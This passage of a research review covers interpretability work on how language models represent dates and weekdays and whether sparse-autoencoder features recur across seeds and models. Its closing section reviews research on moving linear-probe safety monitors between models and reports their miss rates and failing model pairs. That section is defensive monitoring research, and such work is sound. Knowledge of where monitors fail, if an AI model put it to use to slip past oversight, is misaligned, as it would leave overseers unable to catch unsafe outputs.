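Tiblias and colleagues tested whether damaging a shape impairs a model's answers. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions about dates, seasons and parts of the day, and added random noise to its first layer at the token that completes a date or time. Accuracy fell when they added the noise in the subspace that their scaling method had found, even when that subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces with fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The same noise did much less damage in later layers, possibly because the model had already copied the information elsewhere.

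The random subspaces are a weak control because few of their directions carry information about the date. Noise would also reduce accuracy if the model stored the date in those two dimensions but didn't use the distances between dates. The group also found that models with better-fitting shapes tended to answer more accurately (rank correlation 0.51). The correlation held only for the three Llama models that performed above chance, and a model that represents dates more clearly could answer more accurately for many reasons.

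### Llama adds months as ordinary numbers

Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B adds on the circle. For "six months after August", the model could move six steps around the month circle, or it could compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 into February. They found strong evidence for the second method.

To locate the calculation, they first searched the last token of the question for small subspaces where swapping coordinates between two questions changes the answer in a predictable way. For example, moving the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December. These swaps worked more than 95 percent of the time just before layer 18's MLP, the block of neurons that processes each token separately. Just after it, the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer itself worked almost every time. The MLP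 therefore seems to combine the month and the number of months into an answer. The same thing happened at this layer for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

At this layer, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle of months or weekdays at the last token. The circle is present at the token that names the month, but at the last token it appears only around layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the addition.

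Next they moved activations between different kinds of question. Putting the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. For weekdays and hours, activations from sums also produced the matching answer at least 40 percent of the time. In the other direction, the activation from "six months after August" made the model complete a sum with 14. Across the months questions, this worked more than 60 percent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, such as 114.

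Questions that have the same month as their answer but different sums are the most informative. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they would be the same point on a circle of twelve months. When Feucht and colleagues moved the activations from these questions into addition problems, the model gave different numbers. Even for questions that the model had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the transferred activation produced the correct sum in 63 percent of trials.

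The sum takes the form of the base-10 waves that models use for ordinary numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues fitted these waves to addition problems, then used them to change the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. They had to make the waves ten times their normal size, which suggests that the waves they changed are only part of what the rest of the model uses.

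Most of the computation in layer 18 happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86 percent. The 28 include the 16 neurons that matter most for months and the 15 that matter most for weekdays. The 28 neurons fall into groups with different periods, and each group computes the sum modulo its period. A neuron of period 10, for instance, responds the same way to 06:00 and 16:00. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gives more probability to neighbouring answers, which have the wrong parity.

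This result is compatible with the swaps by Engels and colleagues, who tested whether the model reads the day from the circle but didn't test how it adds. But Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B and caution against assuming that other models work the same way. Mistral 7B also has a weekday circle, but its tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so it may have learned a different way to add. Llama and Gemma also respond differently to changes in the base-10 waves, which is another reason for caution.

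### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If a model used the ring as a continuous scale, a position between Monday and Tuesday should mean a time between them, perhaps late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral 7B. Adding "very early" before a weekday moved its activation towards the previous day, and adding "very late" moved it towards the next.

Gupta and colleagues measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B using sentences that gave a time and a day. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring represented time continuously, the times within one day would extend about 26 degrees on either side of midday. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

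They then tested whether the model uses these shifts. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large move along a direction that separates "early" from "late" and lies outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day at that token almost entirely outside the weekday ring.

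Positions between days could also represent uncertainty about the day. In sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", Gupta and colleagues varied how strongly the wording favoured each day. For days two or three apart, the activations formed two clusters, one in the direction of each day. As the wording became more balanced, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring, not around it. For neighbouring days, the clusters were too close together to distinguish clearly.

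The ring's effect on later layers also suggests separate states, since small steps along the ring have less effect near the seven days than between them. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, these regions of low sensitivity also extend inwards and outwards from the ring, like the spokes of a wheel. In GPT-2 XL, the pattern appears only for movements along the ring.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity isn't yet an established sign of a separate state. Weekdays are also an unusually favourable case for finding separate states because there are only seven of them, whereas a ring of colours or a line of ages might be continuous.

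### Smooth steering near the output

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found something that seems to contradict this. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", averaged its layer-28 activations for each correct answer, and joined the seven averages with a smooth closed curve. Moving the activations along this curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the model's prediction gradually through Tuesday and Wednesday, while moving them in a straight line made the prediction jump from Monday to Thursday.

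Distances along the curve also matched changes in the output. To compare them, the group drew a second curve through the model's average probability distributions for the answers. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between the activations were less correlated with the output, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months.

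They also worked backwards from a gradual change in the output, searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting path followed the activation curve better than a straight line did, with an *R*² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays. This is good evidence that the curve matters for the model's output at that layer.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of layer. In their main experiments, they moved the weekday at layer 2, early in the network, and used plain statements such as "On Monday, she missed her train." At layer 28 of 32, few layers remain, so the activation translates fairly directly into probabilities, and a mixture of two neighbouring answers gives a mixture of their probabilities. They checked this on the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Moving the weekday at layer 2 still changed the output in steps, while moving the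 answer at layer 28 changed it smoothly.

Together with the addition experiments, this gives a fairly consistent picture of how Llama-3.1-8B answers a weekday question:

| Where in the model | What researchers found there | What happens when they change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday token, early layers | Ring of the days in the question | The output changes in steps between days |
| Last token, around layer 18 | The sum as an ordinary number, with no reliable weekday ring | Inserting a sum from an addition problem often gives the matching day |
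| Last token, layer 28 | Ring of the possible answers | The output changes smoothly between neighbouring days |

The two rings have the same shape, but one represents the day in the question and the other the day in the answer. A comparison between models would have to specify the token and layer as well as the shape, or it might match the question ring in one model with the answer ring in another.

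### From a shared shape to a shared mechanism

If two models have the same weekday ring at the same kind of token, a researcher can probably read the day there in both. Replacing one day with another may also work in both if the models can do the task, as it did in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Anything more specific, such as turning the ring by half a day or predicting which neurons do the addition, needs a separate test in each model.

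Feucht and colleagues' experiments on Llama, which transferred sums into calendar questions, could be repeated in Mistral 7B and Gemma. If "6 + 8 =" also produced "February" in those models, that would be much better evidence for a shared mechanism than another pair of matching rings. The reverse transfer would also help, because it can show whether a model distinguishes a sum of 3 from a sum of 15.

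A model's mistakes can also suggest how it uses the shape, and checking them takes less work. On a circle, going from December to February is no harder than going from March to May. A model that adds the month numbers first gets 12 + 2 = 14 and needs an extra step to convert 14 into 2. Most of Llama-3.1-8B's errors on shifts of up to one cycle occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as expected if it adds first. A model with the same ring but no such pattern might be adding in another way, though training text could also make some questions easier than others.

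The amount of agreement a researcher needs depends on what they want to reuse. In the modular-addition networks, grouping neurons by frequency works across many training runs, even though the frequencies differ. Similarly, a researcher could use the same tests to look for base-10 addition in a new language model, but would have to find the relevant layer and neurons again.

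## Do automatically discovered features reappear in other runs and other models?

Most of the comparisons so far started with a concept that a researcher chose, such as weekdays or numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary of features directly from a model's activations. If the same features appeared in every model, the whole dictionary would carry over from one model to another.

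If an entry in one model's SAE has no counterpart in another model's SAE, the second model may lack the feature, or its SAE may have learned other features instead. To tell these apart, we need to know how much two SAEs trained on the same model differ.

### Retraining the dictionary on the same model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. Each SAE entry has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the entry responds to an activation, and a decoder vector, which is the direction the entry adds to the reconstruction. The entries come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder vectors and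 once for the decoder vectors. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Two SAEs with about 33,000 entries each, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M from different random seeds, shared 42 percent of their entries. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 entries shared 30 percent. Comparing more seeds increased the share of entries with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs of Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of an SAE's entries still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these had a clear meaning, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single SAE misses features that another run would find.

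These percentages depend heavily on the SAE's design and training. Overlap is higher with smaller dictionaries and longer training. Most of the SAEs in this study were TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* strongest entries for each token. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90 percent of entries shared between seeds, but they used smaller dictionaries and an older type of SAE that penalises the total activity of all entries.

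Penalising large weights also increases agreement between seeds. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) did this for TopK SAEs of Pythia-70M, which raised the share of entries common to three seeds from under 2 percent to about 35 percent of the surviving entries. But most entries didn't survive, and at one setting only 1,699 of 16,384 were left. Smaller dictionaries trained without the penalty might have agreed just as well across seeds, but Jedryszek and Crook left that comparison to future work.

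The similarity threshold matters because a pairing algorithm gives every entry a partner, even when the two are not very similar. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on all the activations with SAEs trained on a random subset. It notes that matching by encoder and matching by decoder can often give an entry the same partner, even when far fewer pairs are closely aligned.

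### Two dictionaries, one plane

An entry in one SAE can fail to reappear in another even when both SAEs cover the same part of the activation space. Suppose a model has a weekday circle, and an SAE covers its plane with three entries pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Positive amounts of two neighbouring entries can reach any point in the plane. A second SAE could cover the plane equally well with entries at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each entry would be 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts, a cosine of 0.5, so no entries would match at a threshold of 0.7.

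If each SAE had ten evenly spaced entries in the plane, every entry would be within 18 degrees of one in the other SAE. Their cosine similarity would be at least 0.95, so all ten would count as shared. The number of matches therefore depends on how many entries each SAE has in the plane, as well as on whether both SAEs represent it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied this kind of ambiguity by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 entries, and only the starting weights differed. They counted an entry as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had an entry with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. They called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. About 52 percent of entries were stable and 10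 percent unstable. Their matching criterion is looser than Paulo and Belrose's, which also required the encoder vectors to match.

Unstable entries often respond to fragments of spelling, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often respond to phrases or groups of related words. The unstable entries also contribute less to GPT-2's predictions. Removing them did less harm than removing a quarter as many stable ones. In a repeat of the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply, so most of the stability depends on what the model has learned.

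Although individual unstable entries rarely reappeared, the subspace they spanned did. The main directions of one SAE's unstable entries accounted for most of the variation among another SAE's unstable entries. However, by one measure of effective dimension, these subspaces fill 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and any two subspaces that large overlap considerably by chance. A classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable entries from their directions provides more specific evidence, because it did about equally well on other SAEs.

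The group then tested whether a shared plane is enough to make entries unstable. They built artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but entries for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different axes within the plane probably don't explain all of this, because 20 entries spread around a plane would be about 18 degrees apart, and nearly every direction would have a close counterpart. The SAEs probably used fewer entries for the plane, or entries that pointed partly out of it.

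The GPT-2 experiments are good evidence that SAEs trained from different seeds cover the same broad regions, but they didn't isolate individual shapes, so they are weaker evidence about something as small as a weekday plane.

### Matching features between language models

Directions can't be used to match entries from different models, because the models have different coordinates and often different widths. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, match them by activity instead:

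1. Run the same text through both models and record how strongly each entry responds to each token.
2. Pair each entry in one SAE with the entry in the other whose activity correlates with it most.
3. Drop pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs that reuse a partner.
4. Put the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs into two tables, with one row per entry, and compare the tables using RSA and SVCCA.

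SVCCA is a version of CCA that first discards directions with little variance. Each row is now an entry instead of an input, so the scores measure whether, for example, the entries for "January" and "February" are related in the same way in both models. As a baseline, Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs and recomputed the scores.

For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for random pairs. Both scores are far above chance. Invertible linear maps don't change SVCCA, so its high score means that a linear map can carry much of one layout onto the other. They can change RSA, and its lower score means that the distances between entries agree only weakly. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two models and got similar best scores of 0.73 for SVCCA and 0.22 for RSA.

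Lan and colleagues also compared entries for one concept at a time. The baseline in this table shuffles pairs within the concept.

| Concept | Pythia-70M and 160M: pairs | SVCCA (shuffled) | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B: pairs | SVCCA (shuffled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
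| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |

All of these scores are clearly above chance except the one for countries in Gemma (*p* = 0.07). The calendar entries are the closest to the weekday circle, but their score doesn't show that either model arranges them in a ring. With more than a hundred pairs, several entries probably respond to the same word, so shuffling entries individually doesn't test their order, just as shuffling individual sentences about weekdays doesn't.

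### How much of the difference comes from the models?

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured the two sources of variation separately. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a recurrent model with the same tokenizer and training text. They trained SAEs on every layer of both models and, for each Pythia entry, found the highest correlation with any Mamba entry over a million tokens. They repeated the search in a second Pythia model with a different training seed and in new SAEs of the original Pythia model.

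| What differs from the original Pythia SAEs | Average best correlation, small models | Models with 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Only the SAE's seed | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| The model's training run | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| The architecture (Mamba) | 0.68 | 0.79 |

In the small models, retraining the SAE lowers the average correlation from 1 to 0.81. Using a different Pythia model lowers it by another 0.08, and switching to Mamba by another 0.04. A researcher who compared only one SAE from each model could therefore attribute differences to the models when they come mostly from the SAEs. Random SAEs scored below 0.20, so chance explains little of the agreement.

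The effect of architecture also depends on the direction of the search. Searching Pythia for matches to Mamba's entries gives an average of 0.74, slightly higher than the average between the two Pythia models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba having a larger proportion of simple entries, which are easier to match.

More than a quarter of Pythia's entries had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Entries that match this closely usually respond to a single token, such as a prefix or a punctuation mark. Entries for broader themes mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two such entries can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples, so a moderate correlation doesn't mean that a feature is missing.

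### One dictionary for several models

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on several vision models at once, which removed the need for matching because the same entries had to reconstruct the activations of every model. The entries they found ranged from colours and textures to parts and whole objects. They also optimised an input image for each model to activate the same entry. Comparing these images shows differences in how the models represent a concept.

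A common dictionary makes models easier to compare, but it provides weaker evidence that they learned the same features independently. The training rewards entries that work for every model, so it can favour common features over ones that matter to a single model. It can also understate what the models share. Wang and colleagues warn that crosscoders, a related method for comparing language models, can represent one shared concept as two separate features if the models respond most strongly to different examples of it.

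### What matching leaves out

Lan and colleagues' similarity scores cover only the feature pairs that pass their filters, typically about 20 percent. For Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, 7 percent passed, and those pairs had an SVCCA score of 0.3. The random baseline doesn't correct for this selection, because it shuffles only the pairs that passed.

In a test with two SAEs of the same small model, filtering out entries for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. Dropping entries for seven randomly chosen tokens had no effect, so the filter doesn't raise the score just by removing data. Selection and scoring also use different information, since Lan and colleagues select pairs by their activity but score them by their directions. The result is therefore evidence of similarity, but only for a favourable subset of entries.

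A low score between models is also hard to interpret, because it may just mean that one of the SAEs is poor. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs from different seeds on Pythia-70M, using about 1 percent as much text as the better SAEs they had downloaded. At matching layers, the two had an average similarity of 0.38, compared with 0.70 between two different Gemma models.

One-to-one matching also fails when one SAE splits a feature into several entries. Suppose one SAE has a single entry for days of the week, and another has seven entries with the same direction, each active on a different day. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in an idealised case, the cosine similarity between the activity of one part and that of the whole is the square root of the part's share of the total squared activity. If all seven days contribute equally,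 that is √(1/7), or 0.38. Each of the seven entries therefore looks like a poor match, although together they reproduce the single entry exactly. To handle such splits, the paper's method lets one entry match several.

They also prove that two entries can point in exactly the same direction but never respond to the same input, or point in perpendicular directions but always respond together.

### Can one matched feature replace another?

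If two entries represent the same feature, removing either should have the same effect on the model. Li (2026) tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, using SAEs trained from different seeds on the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one entry's contribution at a layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the output changed, then did the same for the matching entry in the other SAE. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

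Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings, which differed in model, layer and dictionary size. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when Li shuffled the pairs or used an SAE with random decoder directions. So matched entries are often interchangeable, but in the worst setting about 88 percent of pairs failed, even though both SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same model.

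A formula from the same study helps explain the failures. At the layer where the entries act, the squared difference between their contributions, relative to the squared size of the first, is

error = 1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*.

Here *c* is the cosine between the two decoder vectors, *ρ* is the cosine between their activity across tokens, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. The pass mark is an error of 0.25. The lowest error any *r* can give is 1 − (*cρ*)², so a pair can pass only if *cρ* is at least 0.87. The usual threshold for calling two entries a match is *c* = 0.7. At that threshold, the error is at least 0.51 even if the entries always respond together. The percentages of shared entries reported above can therefore include pairs that couldn't replace each other.

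Although the formula applies before the later layers have run, it incorrectly predicted the result at the output for at most 1.3 percent of pairs in each setting on the first set of test images.

Swapping features between two language models is harder because it requires a map from one model's activations to the other's, and errors in that map could make the same feature look different. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) describes a swap within a single language model. The test replaces an entry at one layer with its match from another layer and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Neither this test nor Li's shows whether features from separately trained language models are interchangeable.

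### Searching for whole shapes

An autoencoder whose entries are shapes might be more reproducible than one that cuts each shape into pieces. The bilinear autoencoder of Dooms and colleagues does this by squaring its measurements before adding them. For a weekday plane with perpendicular directions *v*₁ and *v*₂, an entry could compute

*z* = (*v*₁·*x*)² + (*v*₂·*x*)².

This is the squared distance from the origin within the plane. If the weekdays lie on a circle around the origin, *z* is the same for all seven days. The entry detects that the text names a weekday, and the two separate measurements show which one. Rotating *v*₁ and *v*₂ within the plane doesn't change *z*, so two training runs with different axes still learn the same entry. A sphere needs three squared terms instead of two.

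In principle, this removes the ambiguity that affects ordinary SAEs, but individual entries still agreed by 15 to 50 percent when Dooms and colleagues changed only the penalty that makes entries sparse. The subspaces that all the entries described together agreed by more than 90 percent at similar levels of sparsity. There seem to be many ways to group the same directions into shapes, even when the choice of axes no longer matters.

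These comparisons all involve different autoencoders of the same model, so they don't show whether another language model contains the same shapes. To test that, a researcher could match bilinear entries from two models by their activity on the same text, then use Procrustes to compare where the inputs lie within each matched subspace. This wouldn't require choosing a concept such as weekdays in advance.

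### Subspaces, named features and circuits

Of an SAE's findings, a subspace for a group of related concepts seems the most likely to carry over to other runs and models. Subspaces agree better than single entries across SAEs of one model, and the calendar entries of related models correspond well under a linear map. However, the subspace's coordinates don't carry over. Son and colleagues suggest building interpretability tools on Gemma-2-2B and deploying them unchanged on Gemma-2-9B, but their results don't support this. SVCCA ignores differences that a linear map can remove, whereas a tool would need the correct map to work on the second model. Activations have 2,304 numbers in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger, so a direction from one can't be applied to the other without a conversion.

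A feature that responds to a particular word or punctuation mark probably has a close counterpart in a similar model, while a feature for a broader theme may have only a rough one. Common features are also more likely to carry over than rare ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports that, in SAEs of two text-embedding models, more common features were more likely to have matches in every larger dictionary. Training a second SAE on the original model is a useful check before looking for a feature in another model. If the feature is missing from the second SAE too, its absence from the other model's SAE is only weak evidence that the other model lacks it.

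A feature's name also often doesn't predict its effect. Jedryszek and Crook added the directions of named features to Pythia-70M's activations while it generated text. According to a judge model, the expected effect appeared in only 6 percent of trials, or 13 percent for SAEs with the weight penalty. Since steering along named features rarely worked in the original model, a matching name in another model is no reason to expect it to work there.

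A circuit is a set of components that together perform a calculation. Different models can have circuits that follow broadly the same steps but use different components. Wang and colleagues studied how models continue a repeated phrase. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and "Harry" appears again, the model should predict "Potter". In a transformer, one attention head records which token came before each token, and a second head uses that record to find what followed "Harry" last time. Mamba, which has no attention heads, combines "Harry" and "Potter" with an operation that mixes neighbouring tokens, stores the result mainly in layer 17, and retrieves it when "Harry" returns.

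The two methods are similar, but Mamba stores the pair one token after "Potter". When Wang and colleagues altered the input to layer 17's memory at that later token, the model became much less likely to predict "Potter". Altering it at "Potter" itself, where someone familiar with transformers would look, had little effect.

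## Can a safety monitor built on one model work on another?

Most monitors are linear probes. A probe computes a score *w*·*x* + *b* from the activation *x* at a chosen layer, where the weights *w* and the offset *b* come from training on labelled examples. A score above a threshold raises an alarm. Probes take little compute to run, but a developer who switches to a new model normally has to collect new labelled examples, choose a layer and train again. Reusing the old probe would save that work.

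### Why copying the weights fails

A probe's weights don't fit a model of a different width, and a copied probe can fail even when the widths match. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) copied probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 50 percent. On trivia questions, the probes averaged 96.6 percent on the model they came from and 48.0 percent on the other. Copied probes for unsafe responses averaged 49.7 percent.

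We would expect this if each training run produces a different orientation. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular, so the copied weights measure a direction almost unrelated to the property. Some copied probes scored well below 50, meaning they ranked the examples backwards.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) divides the remedies into two groups. The first translates activations directly from one model's space to the other's, and the second describes both models in shared coordinates. Both rely on knowing which activations in the two models come from the same input.

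### Translating between activation spaces

To carry a probe from model A to model B with a learned map:

1. Run the same unlabelled texts through both models and record the activations *x*_A and *x*_B.
2. Fit a matrix *M* and an offset *c* so that *Mx*_B + *c* is as close as possible to *x*_A. The usual method is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries.
3. Put the translated activation into the old probe. Its score is *w*·(*Mx*_B + *c*) + *b*, which equals (*M*ᵀ*w*)·*x*_B + (*w*·*c* + *b*).

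The result is a linear probe for model B with weights *M*ᵀ*w*. Unlike Procrustes alignment, the map *M* can stretch directions as well as rotate them.

Transferring an intervention requires a map in the opposite direction, from A to B. A steering vector δ is a displacement that researchers add to an activation to change the model's behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) converts A's steering vector into one for B by multiplying it by a matrix fitted to predict B's activations from A's. The map's constant offset cancels because a displacement is the difference between two activations.

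The same direction in A can therefore become two different directions in B, depending on whether it is used for steering or probing. Suppose B has the same two dimensions as A, but values along the first are ten times as large. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), while the probe weights (1, 1) become (0.1, 1). Both results are correct for their purposes, but they are about 79 degrees apart.

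*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tested such maps within model families. Averaged over eight datasets, probes transferred from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Steering vectors that change the language of a response also transferred from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. These are favourable cases because models in one family tend to share training data and design.

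Bakker and Louizos describe two other systems that learn a map. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) fit a separate map for each pair of models to transfer interventions between them. ACT-ViT, a monitor from the same year, first reduces each response to a fixed number of tokens, 100 by default according to *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026). It then applies a linear adapter specific to each language model and sends the result to a shared network trained on labelled activations from several models.

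A learned map also requires choosing which layers to match, since layer 20 of a 28-layer model has no obvious counterpart in a 32-layer one. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) trains a network to choose a mixture of source layers for each target layer, depending on the input. This helps most when the models come from different families or differ in depth.

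### Describing inputs by their angles to anchors

Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues used to compare FastText with Word2Vec, need no learned map. Researchers choose a set of example inputs, called anchors, run them through both models, and describe every other input by how similar its activation is to each anchor's. With *k* anchors, the description has *k* numbers, whatever the width of the model:

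*r*(*x*) = [ angle(*x*, *a*₁), angle(*x*, *a*₂), …, angle(*x*, *a*ₖ) ].

Moschella and colleagues use the cosine of each angle, while Bakker and Louizos use the angle itself.

Suppose two models have two-dimensional activations, and the second model's activations are the first's rotated by 90 degrees. We run three anchor sentences and a new sentence *x* through both models.

| Input | Activation in model A | Activation in model B | Angle to *x* in both models |
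|---|---|---|---|
| New sentence *x* | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | |
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 37° |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | 53° |
| Anchor 3 | (−3, 4) | (−4, −3) | 90° |

A probe that reads the first coordinate gives *x* a score of 4 in model A and −3 in model B, but a probe that takes the three angles as input gives the same score in both. The scores would still match if model B's activations were also ten times as long, because rescaling doesn't change angles.

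Shifting every activation by the same amount changes the angles. For example, if we subtract 3 from the second coordinate of every activation in model A, the three angles become 72, 90 and 162 degrees. Stretching some directions more than others also changes the angles. Relative representations therefore need closer agreement between models than a learned linear map does, roughly the agreement in distances that Procrustes measures.

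### Testing monitors across model families

Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector (131,072 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B), then compute its angle to each anchor's long vector. This avoids having to match layers between models. They then train an ordinary linear probe on the 300 or 600 angles. The probe can learn, for example, that a small angle to certain harmful anchors means a response is more likely to be unsafe.

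They tested three kinds of monitoring:

- Unsafe responses: each model answers 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails and another 1,000 from Toxic-chat, two collections that include harmful requests. A separate model, Llama Guard 3, labels each answer as safe or unsafe, and the probe predicts that label from the activations during the answer.
- Mathematics: the probe predicts from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether its final answer will be correct.
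- Trivia: just before the model answers a multiple-choice question, one probe predicts which option it will choose and another predicts which option is correct.

The safety and trivia tests used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The mathematics test used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

Each model served as the target, with the others as possible sources for the probe. To choose a source without using labels from the target, Bakker and Louizos tested the sources on one another. When Mistral 7B was the target, for instance, they tested each of the other five models' probes on the remaining four, then applied the probe with the best average, unchanged, to Mistral. This method, which they call source calibration, selects a probe but doesn't set the alarm threshold.

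| Task | Target's own probe, raw activations | Target's own probe, angles | Transferred, average source | Transferred, calibrated source | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, BeaverTails | 96.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 81% |
| Unsafe responses, Toxic-chat | 88.6 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 90% |
| Correct solutions, MATH-500 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 78.0 | 88% |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA (two options) | 89.4 | 89.1 | 72.5 | 73.1 | 59% |
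| Correct option, MMLU (two options) | 94.8 | 96.2 | 95.9 | 96.2 | 100% |

The shares in the last column are calculated after subtracting from both scores the 50 points expected from guessing. For BeaverTails, the share is (86.4 − 50) / (94.9 − 50), or 81 percent. Without the subtraction, a probe no better than guessing would keep 53 percent, and the BeaverTails share would be 86.4 / 94.9, or 91 percent.

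Bakker and Louizos report that transferred probes keep at least 85 percent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. They average scores within each of four settings before calculating this share. The two safety datasets average 85.0 with the transferred probe and 91.2 with the target's own probe. Chance is 50, so the share is 35.0 / 41.2, or 85 percent. It is 88 percent for mathematics, 91 percent for the correct trivia option and 99 percent for the option the model will choose. Individual datasets can fall well below 85 percent, as BeaverTails and TruthfulQA do.

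### What the averages hide

A deployed monitor has to work at an acceptable rate of false alarms, and transferred probes do worse by that standard. With the threshold set to flag 10 percent of safe responses, the target models' own raw-activation probes caught 86 percent of unsafe responses on BeaverTails, and the transferred probes caught 64 percent. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 69 and 53 percent.

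Suppose a model writes 10,000 responses, of which 500 are unsafe. Each BeaverTails probe would raise 950 false alarms. The model's own probe would miss 70 unsafe responses, and the transferred one would miss about 182. AUROC makes the gap look smaller because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use.

Transfer also depends on which model is the source and which is the target. On BeaverTails, a probe from Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.9 on Mistral 7B, while a probe from Mistral scored 42.9 on Llama. Probes from Mistral also transferred poorly to most of the other models on that dataset. Across the two safety datasets, average scores were modestly higher within model families (84.9) than between them (80.8).

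On the trivia questions, the correct-option probe transferred better to models that answered correctly more often, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Llama-3.2-3B got only 56 percent of the two-option TruthfulQA questions right, and probes from the other five models averaged 46.4 on it, although its own probe worked well. This may be because the transferred probes mostly detect which option the model is about to choose, which in an accurate model is nearly always the correct one. If so, high scores on easy questions are little evidence that the probe could catch a wrong answer, which is what a monitor would need to do.

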